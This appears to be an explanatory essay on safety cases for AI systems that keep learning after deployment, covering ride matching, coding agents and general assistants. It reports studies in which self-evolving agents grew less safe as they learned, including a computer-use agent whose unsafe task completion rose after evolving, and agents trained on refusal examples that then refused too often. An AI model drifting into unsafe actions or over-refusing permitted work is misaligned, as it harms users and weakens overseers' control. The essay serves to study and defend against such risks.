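For ride matching, a company could make a fairly strong safety case by adding three safeguards to Lyft's published design: caps on the driver values, an automatic switch to the old matcher, and separate monitoring of each district. The main gap would be the lack of evidence that live updates are better than weekly ones. The case would also hold only in ordinary conditions. During an evacuation, a long wait could be life-threatening, so the company should define such emergencies in advance and switch the learner off when one begins.

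The argument for a coding agent fails when harm takes a long time to appear. If a security flaw is found after three months, a five-hour update cycle will have produced about 430 more versions of the agent. Restoring an old version won't remove the flawed code from customers' products. A company can reduce the risk by scanning for security flaws at the gate and requiring a person to review code before it goes live. It could then make a reasonable case for letting the agent learn to avoid irritating suggestions or edits that obviously don't work.

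The safety case for a general assistant fails at the first claim, because the harm a reply can do depends on who reads it. Advice to skip a meal may be harmless to one person and dangerous to someone with diabetes or an eating disorder, so engineers can't write a list of safe replies. Monitoring by group is also much harder than monitoring by district. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model identified vulnerable users from details in their conversations, and a company might not know such a group existed.

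Research on self-evolving agents gives further reason for caution. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term for agents whose own experience changes something they will reuse, such as their weights, memory, tools or working methods. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that such agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Giving them examples of refusals reduced unsafe behavior but made them refuse too often. The experiments ran for up to 800 learning steps, far fewer than a public assistant would take.

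*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports similar declines whether agents change their models, memories, tools or workflows. On a safety benchmark, one agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 39.5% of tasks unsafely before it evolved and 55.3% afterwards. According to the survey, it is still unknown whether an agent can stay safe through repeated changes without human input.

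A company could still let a small part of a general assistant learn in production. For example, it could freeze the language model and let a contextual bandit choose between a short and a long answer that have both passed the same safety checks. The possible actions would then be few enough to test, and the system could fall back to a fixed answer length.
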